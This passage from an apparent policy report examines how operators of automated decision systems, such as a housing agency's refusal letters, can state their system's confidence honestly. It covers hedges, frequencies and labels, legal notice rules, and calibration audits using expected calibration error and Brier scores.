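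Disclosure is unlikely to make a refusal feel fair. In the pass-or-fail experiment by Wang and colleagues, failing lowered workers' fairness ratings by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, while uneven error rates across groups lowered them by 0.41. Some workers read that the organisation published details of the algorithm, including its accuracy, while others read that it published nothing. Disclosure had no significant effect overall, though it made workers react more strongly to uneven error rates. Low fairness ratings from refused claimants may therefore mostly reflect the refusal, which makes them weak evidence against telling claimants more.

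### Acceptance, gaming and excuses

Operators may also worry that admitting doubt will lead people to reject sound decisions. In the housing example, 780 of the 1,000 refusals are correct, and appeals against them would cost claimants £93,600 in total and take up the agency's time. The calculation already includes what claimants pay, and as a group they still gain. The burden on the agency is a reason to make appeals simpler or refusals more accurate, but it is a poor justification for letting people believe that the refusals are more reliable than they are.

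Evidence on whether people accept AI-assisted decisions comes mainly from studies that disclosed an AI's involvement, not how sure it was. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) reports two experiments in which people in Germany imagined being patients at an eye clinic. In the first, with 489 participants, the doctor used an AI system either to highlight features in a scan or to suggest a diagnosis as well. Participants trusted the decision less when the AI also suggested a diagnosis (an average of 5.00 out of 7, compared with 5.37), but their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly (5.42 compared with 5.62). The scenarios did not mention what the AI had concluded or how sure it was.

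Stating uncertainty may even raise trust at first. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers using an AI tool, found that drivers who would see estimates as ranges trusted the tool more before they began using it (4.18, compared with 3.34). The drivers had their own income at stake, but they were choosing whether to follow advice rather than receiving a refusal.

Schoeffer and colleagues mention research on automated job interviews suggesting that it might make sense to withhold some information from applicants to avoid negative reactions. Withholding it helps an organisation whose decisions are sound. But if 22% of refusals are wrong, many negative reactions are justified, and suppressing them makes the errors harder to find.

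Gaming is a different worry, that people who learn how a system assesses them will change their behaviour to get a better result. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found something closer to the opposite. They had 566 people play the borrower in a game for small sums of money. An investor could keep ten units or invest them, in which case the borrower received 30 and chose how many to pay back. Some borrowers learned that a machine-learning model had used their questionnaire answers to predict whether they would repay more than ten. The borrowers chose a repayment for each possible prediction before finding out which one applied to them:

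| What borrowers learned | Average repayment if the prediction was "more than ten" | Average repayment if it was "ten or less" |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction, which the investor had not seen | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| The prediction, which the investor had seen | 13.45 | 9.13 |

Borrowers who were not told of a prediction repaid 12.15 on average. Learning the prediction moved people towards it, mainly when it was wrong about them. Borrowers whose other answers suggested they were inclined to repay generously repaid 13.73 without a prediction, but only 9.49 when the model had predicted a low repayment and the investor had seen that prediction.

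Bauer and Gill suggest that the prediction became a reference point for what others expected. If the investor had seen an unfavorable prediction and invested anyway, borrowers could also tell themselves that the investor did not expect much back. Investing despite an unfavorable prediction did not have the same effect when the prediction came from human experts.

This is a reason to be careful when a system predicts behaviour, such as whether a tenant will fall behind on the rent. A tenant who learns that the agency's system expects her to miss payments might try less hard to make them. That risk does not justify hiding doubt about a tenancy date, because the letter cannot change when the tenancy began. The borrowers also learned only the prediction, not how sure the model was. A prediction of "ten or less, but only 55% certain" might have influenced them less.

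A confidence figure could still help a dishonest applicant who can apply repeatedly. If changing her stated income lowers the certainty of the refusal from 95% to 60%, she knows she is getting closer to approval. The agency can guard against this by checking documents and limiting repeat applications. Withholding the figure from everyone would be excessive, especially as an honest applicant could use it to see that her evidence was almost enough.

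The agency may still use a stated doubt as an excuse and blame the claimant for not appealing. The best safeguard is for the agency to act on the doubt before it sends the letter.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Some systems already send low-confidence cases to a person. *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024) describes such a scheme for marking exams. It compares the credit an AI gives a student for part of an answer with the credit a statistical model would expect. If the gap is above a set threshold, the scheme discards the AI's mark and a teaching assistant marks that part instead. The student doesn't have to interpret a confidence figure or pay for an appeal.

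The housing agency could do the same. Suppose that half of its 1,000 refusals are 95% certain and half are 61% certain, and that both figures are accurate. The average is still 78%, but 195 of the 220 errors are in the less certain half. If caseworkers recheck those 500 files and catch 60% of the errors in them, 117 claimants get their money without appealing.

The recheck still leaves 78 errors among the 383 doubtful refusals that stand, or about 20%. Those claimants have good reason to appeal if an appeal is as likely as the recheck to catch an error, although errors that one person has missed may be harder for another to find. So the recheck does not remove the need to tell claimants about doubt. The letter should reflect the chance of error after the recheck, because the agent's original 61% no longer applies.

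Many people say they want a person involved. *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis* reports that only 15% of the patients surveyed would accept an AI as the sole decision-maker even when it was highly certain, and 91% wanted a radiologist to review a computer's diagnosis. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, participants in Norway said one reason was that a person is easier to hold accountable than a machine.

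Yet in the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, having an employee check low-confidence decisions did not make the process seem fairer. The data were about seven times more likely if the check had no effect than if it had one. Of the 267 participants, 75 said more human involvement would make the process fairer, whether or not their version already included the check. Some wanted Kim to be able to talk to an employee, and 13 wanted a person to make every final decision. A check that people don't see, and that happens only in some cases, may not give them what they want. It can still correct errors, which is the better reason for having it.

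It also matters when the person checking the decision sees the AI's output. In Schaffernak's second experiment, with 570 participants, people again rated the decision less favourably when the AI had suggested a diagnosis and the doctor looked at the scan and the AI's output together. The difference disappeared when the doctor examined the scan first. Participants also worried that a wrong suggestion could bias the doctor. The agency could therefore have caseworkers form their own view of a doubtful file before they see the agent's answer, and then tell the claimant that they did so.

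Passing an uncertain case to a human is most important when the affected person can't act on the doubt, for example because there is no appeal or the decision takes effect immediately. A low confidence figure in the decision letter then mostly adds distress, but the operator should still give the figure to anyone who asks.

### What the law requires in notices

The main EU and US rules on notices to affected people mostly require reasons and a way to challenge the decision. None expressly requires an operator to state how confident its system was.

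The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 22, people can usually express their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court did not say that the explanation must include a confidence figure.

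These rules might not cover the housing refusal, because a caseworker let it stand. But regulators generally hold that human involvement has to be meaningful, so the rules may still apply when a caseworker approves refusals without opening the files. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 with provisions that keep similar rights to information, human intervention and challenge.

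The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits. Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a significant decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. The Act also requires developers to tell operators how accurate a high-risk system is, but does not require operators to tell the people affected. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so operators need to check which dates apply to their systems.

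In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the credit score it used and explain how to dispute errors in the report. The score is probably the closest thing to a confidence figure in these notices, but it predicts whether the person will repay, not whether the refusal is a mistake.

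An operator can therefore usually comply with these rules without stating the system's confidence. Stating a false figure is riskier, because the GDPR requires organisations to handle personal data fairly and transparently. A claimant could argue that printing "95% certain" on every letter, regardless of the system's actual confidence, is neither fair nor transparent.

### What AI developers ask of their models

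Developers' own rules address uncertainty more directly. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also wrote that expressing uncertainty was especially important where a statement could strongly influence what someone does. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

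Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and act. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, which discourages defensive hedging as well as exaggeration.

Both documents guide what a model writes, but not what an operator adds afterwards, such as the "95% certain" in the housing agency's letter template.

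## Choosing the words, numbers or labels

An operator that decides to state its system's confidence still has to choose a form for it. There are at least seven ways for the housing agency to tell the claimant that refusals like hers are right 78% of the time:

| Form | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "78% certain" | Few people notice when it is false, and it may be unclear what the number is the chance of |
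| Frequency | "78 of 100 refusals like yours were right" | "Like yours" may cover very different cases |
| Label | "Medium confidence" | Each reader supplies a different number |
| Range | "Between 70% and 85% certain" | Many people misread what a range covers |
| First-person hedge | "We're not sure, but it seems you are not eligible" | It casts doubt on right decisions as well as wrong ones |
| Impersonal hedge | "It's not clear, but it seems you are not eligible" | It may suggest that the facts are unclear when the system is at fault |
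| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | It is the same on every letter, so it singles out none |

For most letters, it is probably best to give a frequency and explain the reason for the doubt. This is partly a judgement, because researchers have mostly tested hedges on users of AI systems, and in the best experiments on numbers, people judged human forecasters.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

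Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few of them could have answered unaided. Participants could look things up, and three of the four groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot had generated these answers, and four were right and four wrong.

One group saw answers that began with "Yes" or "No". For two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge instead, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The rest of each answer was identical. The fourth group had no AI.

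| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

Compared with plain answers, the first-person hedge significantly lowered confidence and agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, so this is weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". They differed more clearly in how much they wanted to use the system (2.91 out of 5 with the first-person hedge and 3.36 with the impersonal one).

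Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was right. The hedges still helped, because people had been agreeing too readily with a system that was wrong half the time. When the AI was wrong, participants in the first-person group answered correctly 52.0% of the time if its answer was hedged and 43.6% if it was not. When the AI was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. The impersonal hedge raised participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right.

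These figures give a rough idea of when indiscriminate hedging stops helping. If a system is right a share *a* of the time, a first-person hedge changes the percentage of correct answers by

8.4 × (1 − *a*) − 3.0 × *a*

This is zero when *a* is about 74%. For the impersonal hedge, the break-even point is about 57%. The estimates are imprecise, and people might react differently to a better system. But the housing agent's refusals are right 78% of the time, so hedging them at random would probably make claimants worse at judging them.

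### Putting the hedge in the right place

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested what happens when hedges do and don't coincide with mistakes. They showed 210 people recorded moves from a puzzle game in which a person described a piece, and an AI system chose one and placed it where the person could not see it. Participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece.

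When participants saw only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones (AUC of 0.50). The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge only to the messages for wrong moves. With these changes, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

No operator could place hedges that accurately, because that would require knowing in advance which decisions were wrong. In a more realistic version, the hedges followed the model's uncertainty, which barely separated right moves from wrong ones (AUC of about 0.55). Participants deferred to these hedges but did not make better decisions.

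In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, accuracy rose by 9 percentage points in the group shown first-person hedges. Poelitz and colleagues misread that experiment when they cite it as another case in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. They are right, though, that a hedge can't help people distinguish good answers from bad ones if it appears equally often on both. Hedges can do better where a system's internal confidence is more informative. UC Irvine (2025) reports that, in a study by Steyvers and colleagues, adding uncertainty phrasing to language models' answers helped people gauge the answers' accuracy. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of at least 0.75.

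An agency should check how well its automated agent's confidence distinguishes correct refusals from wrong ones before using it to decide which refusals to word tentatively. If it barely distinguishes them, it is better to tell every claimant the overall error rate.

### A plain answer already sounds sure

People don't read a plain statement as neutral, so an agency may not avoid the problem by leaving confidence out of its letters. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate how strongly they believed 24 claims, some factual and some matters of opinion, before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in how detailed they were and in whether their wording was hedged ("might"), plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

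On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Plain responses, but not emphatic ones, also made people more likely to change sides than hedged responses did. Responses with more facts, statistics and citations were more persuasive too. An agency that deletes "95% certain" and leaves "You are not eligible" may therefore persuade claimants just as well, especially if it also cites many regulations.

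The AI was always right in the factual part of this experiment, so people benefited from following it, but claimants would not benefit from accepting a wrongful refusal. In about 10% of trials, participants misjudged which side the AI had taken, regardless of how confident it sounded. This is a good reason to state the decision in the first sentence of a letter.

People may also read confidence into a decision simply because a machine made it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026, University of Waterloo and University College London) reports seven preregistered experiments. In most of them, participants watched another person and a machine, matched for accuracy and speed, make a series of choices, such as which of two images contained a faint pattern. They then rated how confident each had seemed, from 0 to 100.

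In the first experiment, participants gave the robot an average rating of 54 and the person 46. In the third, the only difference was whether the instructions described a person or a computer algorithm, and the algorithm still scored higher (57 compared with 48). The gap was smaller for questions about countries' populations (63 compared with 59), and there was no overall difference for judging emotions from faces.

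Colombatto and Fleming attribute this "illusion of confidence" to beliefs about ability. In their last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm perform better than another. When the two later performed equally well, participants thought the one that had started better was more confident.

Participants saw only choices and response times, not text, so it is an inference that a letter seems more confident when it comes from an AI. If it does, the effect is probably stronger for a tenancy date than for a judgement about hardship. The illusion was also strongest at the start of the experiment, and a claimant who receives only one letter is always at the start. Because faster choices looked more confident, a refusal that arrives seconds after the application may seem more certain than it is.

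Hedges can also disappear before anyone reads them. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that hedged scientific text became more assertive as AI models passed it to one another. Readers found the result more credible than the original and its level of confidence more appropriate. An agency that uses one model to assess claims and another to write letters could lose a hedge such as "the month is hard to read" between the two. It can guard against this by copying the reason for doubt into the letter word for word.

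### What people make of numbers and labels

A percentage expresses confidence precisely, but people are poor at noticing when it is wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants using an overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident. They took its advice about 70% of the time, compared with 57% for participants whose system was well calibrated. The advice improved their accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the well-calibrated group.

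"95% certain" is also ambiguous. A claimant could take it to mean that the refusal is 95% likely to be correct, that the agent is 95% sure it read her documents properly, or that she meets 95% of the conditions for refusal. A frequency removes most of this ambiguity because the agency has to say what it counted: "We checked 100 refusals like yours, and 22 were wrong." Some evidence suggests that frequencies also work better in practice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin-cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues in which a frequency format helped people adjust their reliance on an AI system more appropriately.

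A frequency has a weakness, which is that "like yours" can refer to different groups of cases. If 95% of all refusals are right but only 78% of those based on a scanned document are, the agency could truthfully give either figure to a claimant who was refused because of a scanned document. It should use the narrowest group that fits the claimant's case and still contains enough checked cases to give a reliable figure.

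Ranges are harder to understand. Rollwagen and colleagues built a system that forecast how many nurses a hospital ward would need and displayed 95% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true number 95% of the time. When they tested it with nurses and shift planners, these professionals often misinterpreted the ranges and became less confident in their decisions. Claimants are unlikely to do better. A range makes sense for an amount, such as "we estimate that we owe you between £1,600 and £2,000". For a yes-or-no decision, "between 70% and 85% certain" means the claimant has to think about how uncertain the system's confidence estimate is.

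People disagree about what verbal labels mean, even though such labels seem friendlier than numbers. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked participants to translate a financial adviser's words into percentages. The average was 63% for "likely" and 48% for "unlikely". Answers for "unlikely" varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Some of this variation may be due to a few participants misunderstanding the question, but an agency's readers may also misunderstand its labels.

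Labels such as "high confidence" also hide the cutoff the operator chose. The housing claimant's appeal is worth making only if the refusal is less than 90% certain to be right. If "high confidence" covers everything from 80% to 100%, she cannot tell from the label whether to appeal. The agency can fix this by printing the percentage beside the label.

A general disclaimer gives her even less information. The closest evidence on how people interpret one comes from Kim and colleagues, who asked participants why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. Most said that it had been unable to answer the question properly. A few thought it was protecting itself, including one who wrote that it wanted "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Those hedges appeared on only some answers. If the same sentence appears at the bottom of every letter, more people may well see it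 as self-protection.

### When something unlikely happens

The form of a statement also affects how people judge the speaker afterwards. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, reports three experiments about forecasts of natural hazards. In the first, 291 people read an expert's forecast of how likely lava was to travel 3.5 km from a volcano. The forecast took one of four forms: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants then learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

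An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so this did not make the expert wrong. The expert still lost credibility in every version, most with "unlikely" alone and least with the number alone. Adding the number in brackets after "unlikely" did little to help. When the number came first, participants rated the prediction as significantly more correct than they did with "unlikely" alone.

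The second experiment, with 243 people, concerned a flood or a forest fire. Again, the expert lost the most credibility by saying "unlikely", while "20%" and "10–30%" did about equally well. In the third, with 246 people, credibility did not differ significantly between a single figure, a narrow range and a wide range. The form of the forecast also had little effect on what people said they would do, such as evacuating a city or buying insurance. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper on the same question, found no effect of format on credibility before people knew the outcome.

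Collins and Mandel then showed that numbers do not always protect the speaker. In two experiments with 859 people in total, participants imagined following a financial adviser's forecast about a share price. They then learned how the share had done and judged the adviser. The researchers combined ratings of accuracy, trust, and blame or credit into one measure of credibility:

| Forecast that the share would rise | What happened | Which form was more credible |
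|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or a 20–25% chance | It rose | The number |
| "Unlikely", or a 20–25% chance | It fell | The word |
| "Likely", or a 70–75% chance | It rose | No significant difference |
| "Likely", or a 70–75% chance | It fell | No significant difference |

Collins and Mandel explain this by what each phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so people hear it as advice not to buy. They blame the adviser if the share rises and give the adviser credit if it falls. "A 20% chance" doesn't give such clear advice. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both suggest buying, so the choice between them matters less.

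The refusal marked "95% certain" is a high-probability statement, so the agency would probably gain little by replacing the number with "very likely to be correct". But it could express the same doubt as a low probability, by writing "This decision is unlikely to be wrong." If the decision turned out to be wrong, the agency should expect to lose more credibility than if it had written "5 in 100 decisions like this are wrong". This is an inference, because participants judged human experts who had predicted future events, whereas a tenancy date is already settled.

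Most refusals are right, and in those cases the phrase "unlikely to be wrong" might make the agency look better than the number would. An agency that cared only about its average reputation could therefore have a reason to prefer the phrase. Claimants would be worse off, because the phrase works as advice not to appeal but leaves out the figure they need to decide whether to follow that advice.

### What exactly is in doubt

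A claimant who reads "60% certain" knows how much doubt there is, but not what to do about it. That depends on where the doubt comes from. Imagine three claimants with the same 60%:

| Source of the doubt | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact of the case | The month on a scanned tenancy agreement could be "Mar" or "May" | A clearer copy from the claimant |
| The rule | The scheme's rules do not specify whether a renewed tenancy counts from its original start date | A ruling by a senior caseworker, with the claimant's arguments |
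| The model | The agent has seen very few claims from lodgers | A caseworker who decides without relying on the agent |

If the letter gives only the percentage, the claimant with the blurred scan might pay for legal advice, and the lodger might spend a week collecting documents nobody needs.

Computer scientists make a related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Rollwagen and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible variability in the data, and epistemic uncertainty as the result of limits in the model's knowledge, such as too little training data. These categories are useful to developers but can mislead anyone writing to claimants. For example, if the month on a scanned document is blurred, the uncertainty is irreducible for an agent that has only the scan, but a claimant who has the original can resolve it in a minute.

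The wording of a hedge can suggest where the uncertainty comes from, even when the operator did not intend it to. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, about 52% of the people who saw impersonal hedges thought the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information or that the question was inherently hard, compared with 41% of those who saw first-person hedges. In the impersonal group, 7% blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 21% of the first-person group. A claimant who reads "It is not clear when your tenancy began" could therefore doubt her own paperwork when the date is legible and the agent is at fault.

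It is less clear whether explaining the doubt changes how much people rely on a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were less confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was low, but explaining the uncertainty had no significant effect on their confidence or on how much they said they relied on the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), the effect depended on where in the answer the doubt appeared. When it concerned relations within the AI's reasoning, participants were more confident in the AI than in the baseline version (an average of 3.52 out of 5, compared with 3.24) and less confident in their own answers (4.09, compared with 4.28).

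Neither result is evidence against telling claimants the source. The participants were users deciding how much to trust an answer, but a claimant needs to know which document to send.

### Three versions of the refusal

Suppose the scheme covers only tenancies that began before 1 April. The claimant's began on 2 March, but the agent read "Mar" as "May". An overconfident letter might read:

> You are not eligible for this payment. Our system is 95% certain that this decision is correct.

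The number comes from a template, and the true figure is 78%. The claimant can't see what the agent got wrong, and the only guidance she gets is a false reason not to appeal.

The agency's lawyers might prefer a more cautious version:

> It appears that you may not be eligible for this payment. This decision was made with the help of AI, which can make mistakes, so it may not be correct.

Nothing in this is false, but "appears" and "may" leave her unsure whether the agency has refused her. The agency could send the same words to every claimant, so she learns nothing from them about her own case.

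A specific version would be longer:

> We have refused your claim for £2,000 because we think your tenancy began on 2 May. To qualify, it must have begun before 1 April. Our software read the date from a scan of your tenancy agreement, and the month is hard to make out. If your tenancy began in March, we owe you the money. If you send us a clear photo of the page with the date, a caseworker will check it for free. We recently checked 100 refusals that relied on a date in a scanned document, and 22 were wrong.

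The decision comes first, without a hedge, because the agency has certainly refused the claim. Only the month is in doubt, so the hedge applies only to that. "We think" makes the agency responsible for the judgement, and "our software read the date" shows her how a mistake could have happened. The frequency replaces the percentage and specifies which cases were counted, so she doesn't have to guess what "like yours" means. She also learns which fact would reverse the decision and how to prove it.

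The most useful detail is the date itself. If the agent misread the month without registering any doubt, the agency could not have told her that the month was hard to read. But she can still see the mistake if the letter includes "2 May".

If the agency does know the month is hard to read, it could do even better by asking her for a clearer copy before it refuses the claim.

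## Making stated confidence match how often the system is right

An agency can truthfully write in a letter that 22 of 100 similar refusals were wrong only if somebody has checked 100 refusals. The agency has to compare its system's stated confidence with how often the decisions were right, and change the figure where the two differ. It has to check again later, because a figure that was accurate last year may not be accurate now.

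### Auditing decided cases

For refusals marked "95% certain", the procedure has six steps:

1. Collect decided cases. The agency draws 200 refusals at random from all those it sent out at 95%. Appealed refusals alone would not do, for the same reason that the reversal rate in the nH Predict lawsuit reveals little about denials that nobody challenged.
2. Establish the right answer independently. Two caseworkers who had no part in the refusals decide each claim from the original documents, without seeing the agent's answer or its confidence. A third settles disagreements.
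3. Group the cases by stated confidence. Here there is only one group, but a system that states 60%, 80% and 95% needs three.
4. Compare the stated confidence with the share of right decisions. The auditors uphold 156 of the 200 refusals, or 78%, so the gap is 17 percentage points.
5. Correct the figure. Future letters give 78%, or "22 in 100 were wrong".
6. Repeat on new data. The agency audits a fresh sample at regular intervals, and whenever the agent, the scheme's rules or the mix of applicants changes.

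Based on the sample of 200, the true share of right refusals is probably between about 72% and 83%, which is still below the 90% at which an appeal stops being worth the claimant's £120. The auditors also found 44 people whom the agency wrongly refused. Restating the figure does not compensate them, so the agency should pay them and find out what the agent keeps getting wrong.

A system can be right much less often in regular use than in its pilot. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) describes an automated tool, not based on AI, that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to pick out housing benefit claims for review. In a pilot, 64% of the claimants it marked as high risk were receiving the wrong amount. In regular use, the share was 37% in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23. More than 200,000 people were investigated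 although their claims were correct. If the DWP had used the pilot result to state its confidence in letters to claimants, it would have overstated that confidence by 27 to 30 percentage points in those years.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right decisions, with each group weighted by its size:

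ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |share right − average stated confidence|

For the 200 refusals, which form a single group, the ECE is 0.17. Suppose another system states three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 78% | 17 points too high |
| 75% | 100 | 70% | 5 points too high |
| 55% | 100 | 60% | 5 points too low |

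Its ECE is 0.5 × 17 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a signed version, in which overconfidence and underconfidence offset each other. Here it would be 8.5 points of overconfidence.

The result also depends on how the analyst groups decisions by stated confidence. If decisions with 91% stated confidence are right 99% of the time, and an equal number with 99% stated confidence are right 91% of the time, a single group for "90% to 100%" shows no error. ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones.

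The Brier score avoids grouping. For each decision, take the stated confidence *p* as a number between 0 and 1, subtract 1 if the decision was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average over all decisions, and lower is better. At 95%, each right refusal adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025:

0.78 × 0.0025 + 0.22 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.20

If the agency restates the same refusals at 78%, the score falls to about 0.17:

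0.78 × 0.0484 + 0.22 × 0.6084 ≈ 0.17

Some algebra shows where the improvement comes from. If decisions are right with probability *q*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the squared calibration gap, 0.17² ≈ 0.03, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Overstating or understating confidence worsens the score, so statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

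The remaining 0.17 comes from treating all 200 refusals alike. To reduce it, the agent has to separate safe refusals from doubtful ones. If it accurately stated 95% confidence in half the refusals and 61% in the other half, the average would still be 78%, but the Brier score would fall to 0.14.

### Why overall accuracy misleads the person affected

Suppose a fraud detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of fraudulent claims, and 90% specificity, meaning that it leaves 90% of honest claims alone. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, it sorts 10,000 claims like this:

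| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The detector classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so its operator can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. But only 180 of the 1,160 people it flags, or 15.5%, have committed fraud. A letter telling one of them that the system is "90% accurate" would badly mislead them, even though the figure is true. The overall figure is so much higher because the detector is right 99.8% of the time about people it does not flag, who are unlikely to get a letter.

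A fraud rate of 2% is plausible. The UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a government answer, puts benefit fraud at 2.2% but does not specify whether that is a share of claims or of spending.

The same arithmetic could explain the housing agency's "95% certain". If the agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 794 of 800 approvals and 156 of 200 refusals right, it is right 95% of the time overall. But only 78% of its refusals are right, so the stated figure is 17 points too high for people who are refused. An operator should therefore calibrate confidence separately for each kind of decision, and give people the figure for the kind they received.

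Relative figures alone also don't show how likely a flagged person is to have done something wrong. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a machine-learning model that picks out risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main UK working-age benefit. It reports that the model was about three times more effective at finding fraud risk than a random control sample in 2024–25. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, three times that would be 6%, and 94 of every 100 people flagged would have done nothing wrong. The real rate for advances may well be higher.

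Averages can hide differences between groups too. Suppose 150 of the audited refusals relied on printed tenancy agreements and 50 on handwritten ones:

| Tenancy agreement | Refusals | Upheld | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 150 | 129 | 86% |
| Handwritten | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| All | 200 | 156 | 78% |

A letter that states 78% for everyone understates the case against the first group and overstates the case against the second by 24 points. If handwritten agreements are more common among recent migrants or people renting a single room, those people bear most of the error. The agency should make the same check for disability, ethnicity and other legally protected characteristics. With only 50 cases, though, the 54% could easily be off by 10 points in either direction, so the agency needs to sample small groups at a higher rate than large ones.

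DWP's *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis of the Universal Credit advances* model is a public example of a check broken down by protected group. Such figures are not always available. In October 2026, an MP asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how results varied by protected characteristic. DWP told UK Parliament that it did not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no breakdown. A month later, International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

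### When nobody learns whether a refusal was right

The auditors could settle the £2,000 claim because the tenancy agreement was in the file. Other refusals rest on a prediction. If the agency turns down a rent-deposit loan because its system expects the applicant not to repay, nobody can observe whether she would have repaid it. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. It also describes a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, which arises when only the patients whom doctors select for a definitive test get a definite diagnosis.

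D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Repayment records showed whether the system was right when it was stricter than the human loan officers, but there were no records for loans that it would have approved and the officers had refused.

A randomised trial solves part of the problem, as D'Amour explains in discussing a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 applicants are randomly assigned to loan officers who see AI advice and another 1,000 to officers who don't. Each group of officers approves 500 loans. Borrowers repay 450 of the loans approved by the advised officers and 430 of the others. Because the assignment is random, both groups of officers see about the same number of applicants who would repay, so the advised officers must have turned away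 about 20 fewer of them.

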